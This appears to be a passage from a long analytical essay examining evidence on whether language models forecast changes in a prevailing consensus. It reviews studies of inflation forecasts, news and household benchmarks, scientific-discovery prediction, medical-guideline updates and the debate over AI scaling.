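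GPT-5's success looks less impressive when its estimates are judged hour by hour. The researchers simulated betting one dollar an hour on Polymarket, a prediction market, always on the range that contained the agent's latest estimate. The winning range for March was 2.8 per cent or more. Betting on it in all 128 hours would have earned only $1.70 in total, because the market already charged about 99 cents for each dollar it would pay out. GPT-5 lost $86.50, which means it picked the winning range only about a third of the time, and Qwen3-80B lost every bet.

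By then the rise in inflation was not hard to foresee, so Qwen3-80B made a real error. The error resembles a failure to forecast the reversal of a dominant view, because the agent kept assuming that inflation would stay close to target, as most people had for most of two decades, while evidence against this accumulated. But the researchers didn't record what each agent searched for or read. Qwen3-80B may never have seen a report on gasoline, in which case the error could be due to missing information. Giving all four agents the same articles would separate the two explanations.

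Qwen3-235B, from the same developer, made the opposite mistake a month earlier. When an oil shock hit at the start of March, it raised its estimate for February, although the shock had come too late to affect February's prices much. It also put unemployment at 3.9 per cent for two months in which the actual rate was 4.3 to 4.4 per cent. That looks like an outdated figure the agent never replaced, even though it could search the web.

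### The surge that most people missed

Before 2021, the dominant view was that American inflation would stay low. It had been stable for nearly four decades, and forecasters had come to take that for granted. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, the economist Dalibor Stevanović studied what happened when that stability ended.

Annualised monthly inflation averaged 6.93 per cent in 2021. Average forecasts made that year by professional forecasters, companies and official institutions ranged from 2.65 per cent (the Congressional Budget Office) to 4.49 per cent (a daily nowcast by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland). These sources measured inflation differently and updated at different times, so the exact size of each error means little. But in February the median professional forecaster still expected about 2.5 per cent for the year.

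People who remembered the 1970s predicted the rise in inflation somewhat better. In a New York Fed survey from February 2021, respondents over 60 typically expected inflation of 4 per cent over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3 per cent. By the middle of the year, the older group expected close to 6 per cent and the younger group still expected less than 5. The gap had disappeared by 2024, after younger people had also lived through a surge in inflation. However, older respondents had expected higher inflation even before 2020, so part of their success came from a habit that had made them less accurate in years of lower inflation.

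Stevanović then forecast 2021 using only data up to December 2020. He used an ARMA model, a standard formula that predicts a series from its latest value and latest forecast error. Fitted to the full history, the model gave about 3.5 per cent for the whole year. Fitted only to 1973–1980, it came much closer to the actual path. Another version added the model's errors from 1978 and 1979 to its forecast and gave 6.83 per cent.

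The formula used only decades of calm data, with no news or opinions about inflation, yet it made roughly the same mistake as the professionals. It was extrapolating, while many of the professionals had probably treated a consensus as structural, since Stevanović argues that the warning signs were public by December 2020: record pressure on supply chains, rising commodity prices and loose monetary policy. Nobody could have determined from the forecasts alone which failure had occurred.

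The 1970s comparison is also easier to choose now than it was at the end of 2020. A forecaster who applied it every year would have predicted many surges that never came. Stevanović argues that the signals at the end of 2020 justified the comparison, and a version that selected past periods by oil price growth supported his result. But one surge isn't enough to show how often such signals give false alarms.

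Stevanović also asked Claude and ChatGPT to forecast 2021 inflation in the roles of an experienced economist, a young one and a neutral one, using the data available at each of four successive dates. At the early dates, the models forecast higher inflation in the experienced role than in the young one. The difference shrank as more data arrived, much as it had between older and younger households.

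Both models could have learned the outcome in training. Stevanović's solution was to study only the difference between the roles. Suppose each forecast is the sum of an honest estimate $g$ and a shift $\lambda$ caused by knowing the outcome. The difference between the experienced role $E$ and the young role $Y$ is then

$$\Delta = (g_E - g_Y) + (\lambda_E - \lambda_Y)$$

Stevanović assumes that knowledge of the outcome shifts both roles equally, which would make the second bracket disappear. This assumption may be wrong, because the models' training text could include reports that older people had expected the surge. A model might then rely more on its knowledge of the outcome when playing an experienced economist than when playing a beginner.

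Even if the assumption holds, the experiment shows only that a role in the prompt can change how much a model's forecast depends on a period's consensus. It doesn't establish how a model forecasts without an assigned role, and the 2021 surge can't be used to test this in models trained later because of leakage.

It would be interesting to ask the question of a model trained only on text from before the inflation surge. Google searches for "inflation" and *Wall Street Journal* coverage of it stayed flat until May 2021, so the training data for a model with an April 2021 cutoff would have contained little about the danger.

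### Falling accuracy in the news

Models are often less accurate about recent news than about older news, which might suggest that their answers still reflect outdated views. The best-known figures are for an older generation of models and come from *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025). Dai, Teehan and Ren built Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns each day's news into forecasting questions, and analysed 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions covering January 2020 to December 2024.

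Over those five years, average performance fell by 21.55 per cent on the true-or-false questions and 11.33 per cent on the multiple-choice ones. Letting the models consult an archive of news articles could improve their answers, but accuracy still declined.

As in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, much of this decline may only reflect the presence of the early questions' outcomes in the models' training data. The archive doesn't remove the advantage on early questions, because articles published before the event help with early and later questions alike, and the training data may still include the early outcomes.

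The way Dai and colleagues wrote the questions may also have affected the results. A language model wrote questions from each article, which contained the answers, and some of these questions would have been strange to ask beforehand. One was where the second known human case of bird flu in the United States would be reported by March 2024, which assumes there would be a second case. Another was which player would go on the injured list before a New York Mets game. A model can get such questions wrong for reasons other than an outdated view.

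Dai and colleagues also changed the models that wrote and checked the questions after September 2024, so questions from the last few months may differ in difficulty from earlier ones. Four people checked a sample of 60 questions. Their overall verdict on whether to keep a question matched the software's 85 per cent of the time, but they often disagreed with one another.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen language models on 32 tasks drawn from six surveys of American households. In a typical task, the model reads about a household, its recent history and the state of the economy, then predicts what the household will spend or whether someone will have a job next month. The paper set aside all data released after February 16, 2026, which was later than most of the models' cutoffs. On tasks with numerical answers, it found no large, systematic change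 in performance after that date.

They suggest that training text rarely contains the answers of individual households, so the models had little to remember in the first place. The prompts also supplied recent information that a model would otherwise have had to know. (The test is less clean for GPT-6 Astra, whose stated cutoff is later than February.)

A decline in scores over the years can also come from the test itself. Thomas and colleagues ran two versions of GPT-5.6 on two benchmarks and sorted the scores by year. Scores fell over time on questions about which papers a scientific article cites, but rose on questions about the news. The news questions ended in 2020, years before the models appeared, so a training cutoff can't explain the rise. Zhu and colleagues got erratic results with questions from a forecasting platform. Dai and colleagues argue that this was partly because there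 were few early questions and the mix of questions changed over time.

A fall in accuracy after the cutoff is therefore poor evidence that a model treats old views as permanent.

### Do models expect too little change?

Household surveys allow a more direct check, because each answer has an earlier one to compare it with. Huang and colleagues used a baseline that repeats each household's previous value. The best language model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an average error 12.2 per cent below this baseline on numerical tasks. A conventional machine-learning program trained separately on each task did better, at 19 per cent below.

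On tasks with categorical answers, the models chose the most common outcome too often, which was usually the status quo. One task asked whether unemployed workers would still be unemployed a month later. Only half were, but Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted it for 94 to 100 per cent of them. The models failed to predict any of the cases in which a worker stopped looking for work and left the labour force. On five of the nine categorical tasks, GPT-6 Astra chose the most common outcome every time.

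The format of the answers could produce much of this apparently strong bias towards the status quo. Suppose every worker has a 50 per cent chance of staying unemployed, a 30 per cent chance of finding a job and a 20 per cent chance of leaving the labour force. A forecaster who knows these odds and has to name one outcome will answer "unemployed" for everybody. The same forecaster would show no bias if asked for probabilities, because it would give a 50 per cent chance of staying unemployed.

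The prompts did contain details that might distinguish one worker from another, so some of the error may be real. How much a forecaster could learn from those details is unclear. The program trained on each task was only slightly better than Fable 5.1 at such questions, with an average score of 0.432 against 0.413. (The score is macro-F1, which gives rare and common outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1.)

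When the task did involve probabilities, the models made the opposite error. Some surveys ask people how likely they think various rates of inflation are, and the models had to predict a person's next set of probabilities. On the ordinary tasks of this type, which involved no change of policy, 26.9 per cent of people repeated their previous answer exactly. No model beat the baseline of predicting no change, because the models underestimated how persistent people's beliefs are.

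Huang and colleagues then separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 beat the baseline on the changed answers but lost more on the unchanged ones than they had gained. The comparison is a little unfair because the baseline is always exactly right when nothing changes. Splitting results by outcome has the same weakness that Lerch and colleagues identified in judging forecasters only after a disaster. But the models also did worse than the baseline across all the answers, so they seem to have expected too much change.

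The models also overestimated how strongly people would react to changes in income. One question asked how much of a permanent 10 per cent rise in income a household would spend or donate. The typical household said 5 per cent, while Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30 to 40 per cent. Economics textbooks often teach that people spend most of a lasting rise in income, so the models may have repeated this dominant view instead of predicting what people would say. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the models could equally have misjudged how people answer surveys.

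These results concern changes in people's own jobs, beliefs and spending, not reversals of a public consensus. They still count against the idea that language models predict everything will stay as it is, because the same models predicted too little change in jobs and too much in beliefs and spending.

The lean towards "yes" that Spiro and Bosse and colleagues found on forecasting questions fits that mixed picture, but it is only a rough guide to whether models expect change, because "yes" can mean no change, as in "Will the governing party keep its majority?" Daily Oracle is no more helpful, since its true-or-false questions came in pairs, one written to have the answer "yes" and the other "no", whatever the events were.

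To measure directly whether a model is biased toward or against predicting change, researchers would need to mark which answer to each question would continue the present state before the outcome is known. They could then compare the average probability the model gave to change with the share of questions that ended in change.

To test the effect of dominant views, the tester would also have to mark which current conditions most writers expected to last. Many have no consensus behind them, such as an incumbent's hold on office before a close election. If the model underestimates change only where a consensus exists, opinions in its training text are a plausible cause, but if it does so equally everywhere, a general tendency to predict the status quo would explain the results.

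## Results from science and medicine

Scientific discoveries do not follow a schedule, and nobody surveys experts each month about which findings will be published next. Researchers who test whether language models can predict scientific change therefore write most of their questions from papers that have already been published. This gives them thousands of questions, but only about discoveries that worked.

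### Four questions about each discovery

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. Most are findings from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest are widely read AI papers and records on AI benchmarks. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into questions, and Grok-3 removed the faulty ones, which left 17,429 questions.

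Each question requires a model to predict whether a result will appear by a given month, choose which of four methods will produce it, propose a method of its own, or predict the month in which the result will appear. The table gives scores on events after each model's cutoff.

| Model (cutoff) | Will it happen? | Which method? | Own proposal, out of 10 | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
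| GPT-5.4 (August 2025) | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.04 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (January 2025) | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.02 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 (July 2024) | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.18 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o (October 2023) | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.26 | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B (June 2024) | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.86 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 (December 2023) | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.49 | 4 months late |
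| Guessing | 50% | 25% | | |

All six models did much better than chance at picking the method. However, GPT-4o wrote the three wrong options and the right one came from a real paper, so a model might sometimes recognise the real one by its style or detail. Showing the models the four options without the question would show how much this helped.

When the models had to propose a method themselves, they rarely proposed the one the researchers had used. GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with the actual method, although its proposals were feasible and fairly detailed (6.2). These scores are rough, because another language model assigned them, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human graders (0.34 on 60 answers).

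In one published example, GPT-5.4 had to predict how researchers would strengthen pain relief from opioids without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. It reviewed the evidence and chose drugs that only partly activate the opioid receptor. The researchers had instead used drugs that favour a less familiar step, the release of a signalling molecule from the receptor's partner protein. The model chose the better-supported idea and was wrong, but a single example can't show how often that happens.

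### Worse than always answering "no"?

GPT-5.4 was 49.1 per cent accurate at predicting whether a result would appear. Wu and colleagues point out that answering "no" every time would have been 57.03 per cent accurate.

Always answering "no" wins because most of the questions have that answer, which the models had no way of knowing, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds. The questions with the answer "yes" describe findings that papers reported. For the others, GPT-4o altered a finding so that the paper no longer supported it. For example, one paper reported a film one micrometre thick that blocked about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference, and the altered question asked about 75. Of the 6,411 questions, 3,656 (57.03 per cent) were altered.

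The scoring also differs from its description. According to the paper, each model's score is the average of its accuracy on real findings and its accuracy on altered ones, so always answering "no" would score 50 per cent. But Llama 3.3 was right on 93.2 per cent of the real findings and 9.2 per cent of the altered ones, which averages 51.2 per cent, and the paper reports 45.3. That is its accuracy on all the questions pooled, so it can be compared with the 57.03 per cent for always answering "no". If we average the two accuracies instead, the six models score between 47.6 and 51.6 per cent over the whole set, and GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher than always answering "no". By either method, the models could hardly tell real findings from altered ones.

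Perhaps nobody could have answered these questions reliably. In a separate run on 500 events, GPT-5.4 searched the live web, where it could find the papers themselves, but scored only 59.9 per cent. In one case it found the right paper on metal catalysts and answered "yes", overlooking a condition about particles smaller than two nanometres that GPT-4o had added to the question. An altered question also counts as "no" because one abstract doesn't support it, even if another laboratory has achieved the result.

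The "yes" questions have a different problem, because they all come from findings that did appear. Almost any finding described in as much detail as these is unlikely to appear by a given month, so a well-calibrated forecaster would get most of the questions wrong. When asked whether the opioid result would appear by December 2025, GPT-5.4 sensibly said no, reasoning that "the base rate for this exact finding appearing" by then was fairly low. Lerch and colleagues described the same problem in judging forecasters only after a disaster.

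Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to more than 90 per cent of both kinds of question, while GPT-OSS-20B answered "yes" to about 20 per cent. These results also don't support the idea that all models predict that things will stay as they are, and a shared view of science doesn't explain the models' different habits.

### Are the date forecasts really too late?

Every model in the table predicted discoveries later than they happened, a pattern Wu and colleagues call "temporal conservatism". Most writing about a field describes what the field has not yet achieved, so a model trained on it might well predict that change will come later than it does. But the test would make even an unbiased forecaster's predictions look too late.

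Suppose 200 advances are each as likely as not to arrive within two years, and the chance of arrival, for those still to come, is the same every month. An unbiased forecaster names the median date, 24 months away, for all of them. About 100 arrive in time to enter a two-year test set, and every one of those arrives before its forecast date. The chance of arrival within $t$ months is

$$P(T<t) = 1-2^{-t/24}$$

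which reaches 25 per cent at about ten months. Half of the advances in the set will therefore have arrived by month ten, and the median forecast will look 14 months late. That is more than the median error of five of the six models.

The effect is stronger when the window is short. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025 and the events end in March 2026, so any forecast that placed an event more than seven months after the end of the training data was bound to be late.

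The short window also explains why GPT-5.4 compares so badly with a constant guess in the paper. A date forecast that is $d$ months off scores $e^{-0.1d}$, so an exact answer scores 1 and one that misses by a year scores 0.30. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.270 on later events, while always naming the average date of those events would have scored 0.857. Someone can work out that average only after the events have happened, but a forecaster who knew only that every answer lay within the next seven months could have done nearly as well by naming the middle of the period.

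The wording of the questions may also explain some of the lateness. One question asks "by which date in the future" an AI system will reach 21.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The answer is June 2025, before GPT-5.4's cutoff, so a model that took the wording literally would have to give a date that was too late. This may be why DeepSeek R1 scored lower on the dates of events before its cutoff (about 0.15) than on those after it (0.33), even though memory should have helped it with the earlier events.

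DeepSeek R1 also gave inconsistent forecasts. It put the chance that a system of limited size would reach three specified benchmark scores by August 2025 at 70 per cent, but when asked for the date this would happen, it forecast July 2026. The first forecast was right and the second was eleven months late, so the form of the question affected the answer here more than any estimate of how fast AI was improving.

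These results do not show that the models' dates are unbiased. To find out, a tester would have to include advances that had not yet happened and check whether about half of them arrived by the median date the model gave for each.

### Questions with no answer yet

Wu and colleagues also wrote a set of live questions, which avoids choosing only discoveries that succeeded. One concerned OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents operate a computer. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6 per cent, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 per cent in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

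This is better evidence than the main test that the models forecast reversals too late, but it is only one question. It also has a milder form of the same bias. When a live test asks on one day when many events will happen, the questions about events that happen soon are resolved first. The earliest results therefore tend to make forecasts look too late, and the full set is needed to tell whether they are.

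Some of the live questions come closer to real reversals than anything in the main test. One is how high global carbon dioxide emissions will be in 2027, and all six models forecast a higher figure than in 2025. Another is whether a model that isn't a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, will top a well-known leaderboard by the end of 2028. Both outcomes could go against what most writers expect. A single emissions figure doesn't show the probability a model gives to a fall, so it would help to ask for that too.

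Most events in the main test are advances within a field, such as a better catalyst or a new way of reading heart scans, that don't change the field's main beliefs. The test therefore provides little evidence about how models forecast reversals of a dominant view. Wu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the same limits apply to forecasting the course of whole fields or changes of scientific paradigm.

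### A comparison with people

Wu and colleagues gave people the same evidence as GPT-4o to check whether the questions were impossible. The evidence came from a web search restricted to earlier material, and the study covered 100 AI events.

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Which method? | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Date score (maximum 1) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

People did better than GPT-4o at everything, which suggests that the model missed useful information in the evidence. But the people took part after many of the events had happened. Although they skipped any question whose paper or result they thought they recognised, they could still have known roughly how far AI had come by 2025. Testers worry about this kind of indirect leakage in models, and here it favours the people.

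GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models in the test. GPT-5.4 picked the right method for 82 per cent of all the AI papers, but many of those papers came from before its training cutoff, and nobody has compared it with people on the same questions.

Wu and colleagues also tried to separate missing knowledge from poor forecasting by varying what the models could search for. On dates of events after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 without search, 0.31 when it could search only for earlier material and 0.75 when it could search for anything. They call the 0.44 difference between the last two scores a "forecasting gap". But a model with unrestricted search can read the publication date. No forecaster could close that gap from earlier evidence, so it mostly measures the benefit of knowing the answer. The 0.07 gain from searching earlier material is more informative, because it shows that the model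 did only slightly better after reading more about the period before the event.

### When models beat the experts

Language models have outperformed specialists in other tests. The best known is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Models and neuroscientists compared two versions of an abstract, the published one and one with the result changed, and chose which was real. The models were right 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 per cent.

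The researchers counted a model as choosing the version to which it assigned the higher probability as text. If most published results match what their field expected, a model can score well just by picking the version that agrees with the prevailing view.

In a hypothetical test of 100 pairs, the real result is the expected one in 80 and a surprise in 20. A model that always picks the expected result scores 80 per cent but misses every surprise. A model that gets 64 of the 80 expected results and 12 of the 20 surprises scores only 76 per cent, so it would rank lower even though it would be far more useful to anyone worried about reversals.

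The experts' score is a reason to doubt that agreement with prevailing views fully explains the models' performance. Neuroscientists also know the prevailing views of their field and could have chosen the results that fit them, yet they scored 63 per cent. Perhaps they knew the expected result only in their own specialty, whereas the models had read about every specialty. It would help if other experts marked which result they would have expected, without knowing which version was real, so that the surprising results could be scored separately.

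Researchers also know the result when they write an abstract's opening sentences, and they probably choose background that leads up to it. A model that picks the matching ending may be using cues in the writing rather than predicting how the brain behaves.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) came closer to testing forecasts by comparing how well language models and human experts predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that had extra training on such comparisons and could look up papers was right on 64.4 per cent of 45 pairs, compared with 48.9 per cent for human experts.

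Those percentages mean that the model was right on 29 pairs and the experts on 22. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the model runs from about 50 to 78 per cent, which is compatible with anything from guessing to real skill. The experts did no better than chance. There may be no consensus on which of two new ideas will win, so it is less obvious that a model could score well by agreeing with one. But a model trained on past comparisons can learn which kinds of idea have been winning lately. That would work well until other kinds began to win, and a test set drawn from the same few years would hardly reveal the weakness.

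### Papers that a model finds improbable

If a model has learned the views of its time, papers that challenge those views should have high perplexity. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used five open models to compute the perplexity of more than two million abstracts, all from papers published after each model's training data ended. They then looked at how other scientists had received the papers.

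A panel of 11 scientists named papers they found surprising and unsurprising. With Llama-3-8B, the surprising papers had an average perplexity of 13.20. The unsurprising ones averaged 9.14, almost the same as research articles in general (9.15). Papers linked to *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 averaged 12.25. Award-winning conference papers also had higher perplexity than other conference papers.

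Reviewers seemed less sure about the improbable papers. They used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often and, according to most of the models, were less confident in their ratings. In the natural and social sciences, improbable papers appeared more often in both the most and the least prestigious 5 per cent of journals. Those in the top journals attracted fewer citations at first. In the arts and humanities the pattern reversed, and the most prestigious journals published fewer improbable papers.

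Many of these relationships are weak. The correlation between perplexity and a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it, was as low as 0.04 in the sciences. A correlation that small means perplexity accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation, and it is statistically significant only because there were over a million papers.

High perplexity also doesn't show that a paper is right. Research articles that journals later retracted had an average perplexity of 12.09, about the same as the celebrated ones. A paper can have high perplexity because it overturns what its field believed or because something is wrong with it.

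Wording could also affect perplexity. When Zhang and Evans replaced words with synonyms, perplexity shifted by less than half a standard deviation, so phrasing alone doesn't explain it. But the most improbable phrase in the abstract they use to illustrate the method is "distortions-sensitive", which is odd English as well as an unusual idea.

Together, BrainBench and Zhang and Evans's finding don't quite show that a model that picks the more probable text must miss breakthroughs. BrainBench compares two endings to the same abstract, whereas Zhang and Evans compare different papers. A paper on an obscure subject may have high perplexity throughout, and the model may still assign a higher probability to its true result than to the false one. To connect the two findings, someone would have to run the BrainBench test on papers that experts had called surprising.

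Scientists don't consistently reject work to which a language model assigns low probability, and such work sometimes wins prizes. A model that gave low forecasts to claims just because their text was improbable would therefore undervalue some of the work that later mattered most. The study doesn't show that models do this when asked for a probability.

### When the consensus has already changed

Medicine has many cases in which an official consensus changed on a known date. Most of the studies test whether models reflect such changes after they happen, rather than whether models can predict them.

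Suppose guidelines recommended a drug until 2024 and then advised against it. A model with a 2026 cutoff that still recommends the drug is out of date and clearly wrong, although its training text probably contained the new advice. A model with a 2022 cutoff never saw that advice, and if it gave the change a five per cent chance, it may have judged the evidence of 2022 correctly. Its forecast can only be judged alongside many others, including forecasts about advice that stayed the same.

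The two failures might have a common cause. Twenty years of articles recommend the drug and only two years advise against it, so a model that follows frequency would tend to repeat the old advice, much as T5 kept naming Janet Yellen after she had left the Federal Reserve. The same imbalance could make an earlier model overestimate the chance that the advice would last. But either failure could also occur alone. A model could state every current guideline correctly and treat all of them as permanent, or it could give outdated advice even though its forecasts reflect how often medical advice changes.

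The clearest examples of outdated answers come from MedChangeQA, a set of 512 questions in *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) on which the verdict of medical reviews changed over time. All eight models in the study relied to some extent on outdated knowledge. TempoMed-Bench, released in 2026, follows guidelines through successive versions. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tested on it had trouble with historical recommendations and answered inconsistently across time, and that letting them search helped only to a limited extent. The trouble with historical recommendations is hard to explain by a preference for the past alone, since a model with only that bias should have known them well.

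Zeng and colleagues built on the guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench to study 1,709 changes in individual recommendations. They defined three conditions:

- *Closed-book*: the model sees only the clinical topic and gives current advice from memory.
- *Prior-only*: it also sees the old recommendation and its year.
- *Full evidence*: it sees the old recommendation together with supporting passages from the new guideline.

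Comparing the first two conditions would show whether seeing the old consensus makes a model more likely to return to it, but the paper reports results only for full evidence. In that condition the prompt includes the new guideline, so the task is closer to careful editing than to recall, and very different from forecasting.

Even so, the models often left something out.

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included every important part |
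|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

In a detailed analysis of Qwen3-4B, 41.5 per cent of answers were incomplete in some way, while only 5.9 per cent kept outdated guidance. Common faults were leaving out a condition, stating the wrong strength of recommendation or applying the advice to the wrong patients. The prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which probably contributed to the omissions. Longer recommendations were less likely to be reproduced in full.

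Replacement, in which a guideline swaps one piece of advice for a substantially different one, is the category closest to a reversal. Qwen3-4B reflected 94.5 per cent of these changes but fully incorporated only 41.1 per cent. There were only 73 replacements, and their lower rate was no longer significant after adjustment for other features of the recommendations and for multiple comparisons.

Models repeated outdated guidance most often when a guideline changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7 per cent) and least often when it added a new one (3.0 per cent). Zeng and colleagues use additions as the baseline for their statistical comparison. But by their definition an addition replaces no earlier recommendation, so higher rates for other kinds of change are unsurprising.

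GPT-5 extracted the changes, verified them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could have affected the whole study. Two surgeons therefore assessed 300 answers, in a sample that overrepresented replacements and some other types. They judged that 92.3 per cent reflected the change and 52.0 per cent included all of it. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were still consistent with the new guidance.

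When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first, outdated guidance fell from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent of answers and clinical correctness rose from 80.2 to 82.6. The share of complete answers rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. If reliance on old advice caused the gaps in the answers, the instruction should have closed some of them.

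## A worked case: the belief that AI capabilities scale with compute

A medical guideline changes on a known date, when a panel publishes a new version. Nobody can withdraw the belief that AI capabilities rise with compute in that way, and part of it can fail while the rest holds. People who write that "scaling works" may mean any of three claims:

- *The loss claim*: a language model's loss falls as a power law as its training compute grows.
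- *The pretraining claim*: larger pretraining runs are the main source of progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text.
- *The progress claim*: the best AI systems will keep becoming more capable.

If a tester asks a model whether "scaling will continue", the answer could be about any of these claims. By late 2026 the pretraining claim had weakened, but the progress claim still held.

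### What the scaling laws cover

The loss claim goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws that held over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the numbers in 2022, in what researchers call the Chinchilla scaling laws. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, write the 2022 version as

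$$\hat L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes. Compute is roughly $C = 6ND$. If a developer divides its compute between parameters and data in the best way, the law implies

$$L(C) - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Suppose both exponents are 0.3. Ten times the compute then removes about 29 per cent of the loss above $E$, and a hundred times removes about half. A developer that spends ten times as much may well be disappointed by the modest improvement, even though it matches the law's prediction.

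A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a higher benchmark score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that among models that had only been pretrained, those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less.

The pretraining claim also assumes that developers can't get the same improvement for less money some other way, so it can be wrong even if the loss claim is exactly right.

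### How "scaling is over" became popular

According to *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, December 2024), the dominant story in the technology industry after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 was that further scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence and then to superintelligence. The boldest predictions gradually faded, they write, but until November 2024 the industry still expected model scaling to continue for the foreseeable future.

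Then The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, probably the best-known advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing.

Commentators quickly took this up. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, wrote that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, was not reliably better than GPT-4, and that an era of explosive growth might be ending. Platformer made the claim in its headline, *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, but noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to deny it. Booth (2024), in TIME's *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, quoted a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, on the shortage of good data for reasoning and mathematics.

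Narayanan and colleagues thought the change of mood was based on very little new information. Developers had apparently trained larger models without releasing them, but the training runs might have had technical faults, the models might not have been enough of an improvement on GPT-4 to be worth releasing, or the developers might still have been improving them. According to the essay, the story changed so fast because the excuse that new models were just taking longer had become less convincing, one company's admission made the next one easier, and OpenAI's new model o1 let companies say they were switching to a better method.

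o1 was one of the first *reasoning models*, and its gains came partly from spending more compute while answering, which researchers call inference scaling. The new dominant view, according to Narayanan and colleagues, was that the scaling of models was dead and inference scaling was the way forward. They considered the first half premature. They also point out that Sutskever had reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and reason to play it down once he ran a start-up with far less capital.

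Three news reports had produced a wave of articles that added little new evidence. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, on December 20, 2024. But the next day, according to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, headlines in four major American publications still suggested that progress was slowing, and most big news sites did not mention o3.

### What happened to capabilities

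Epoch AI combines the scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. These are some of the scores in its data from September 2026:

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | No | 113.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
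| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Yes | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |

The best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, while the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The progress claim therefore held while people were announcing a slowdown.

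GPT-4.5 was the clearest test of the pretraining claim. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 but scored five points below o1, which was already two months old. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and considered this a disaster.

Earlier whole-numbered versions of GPT had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 did not follow this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, so this is an outside estimate.

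The reason is mostly cost. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that turns the raw model into a useful one. New techniques for training models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed.

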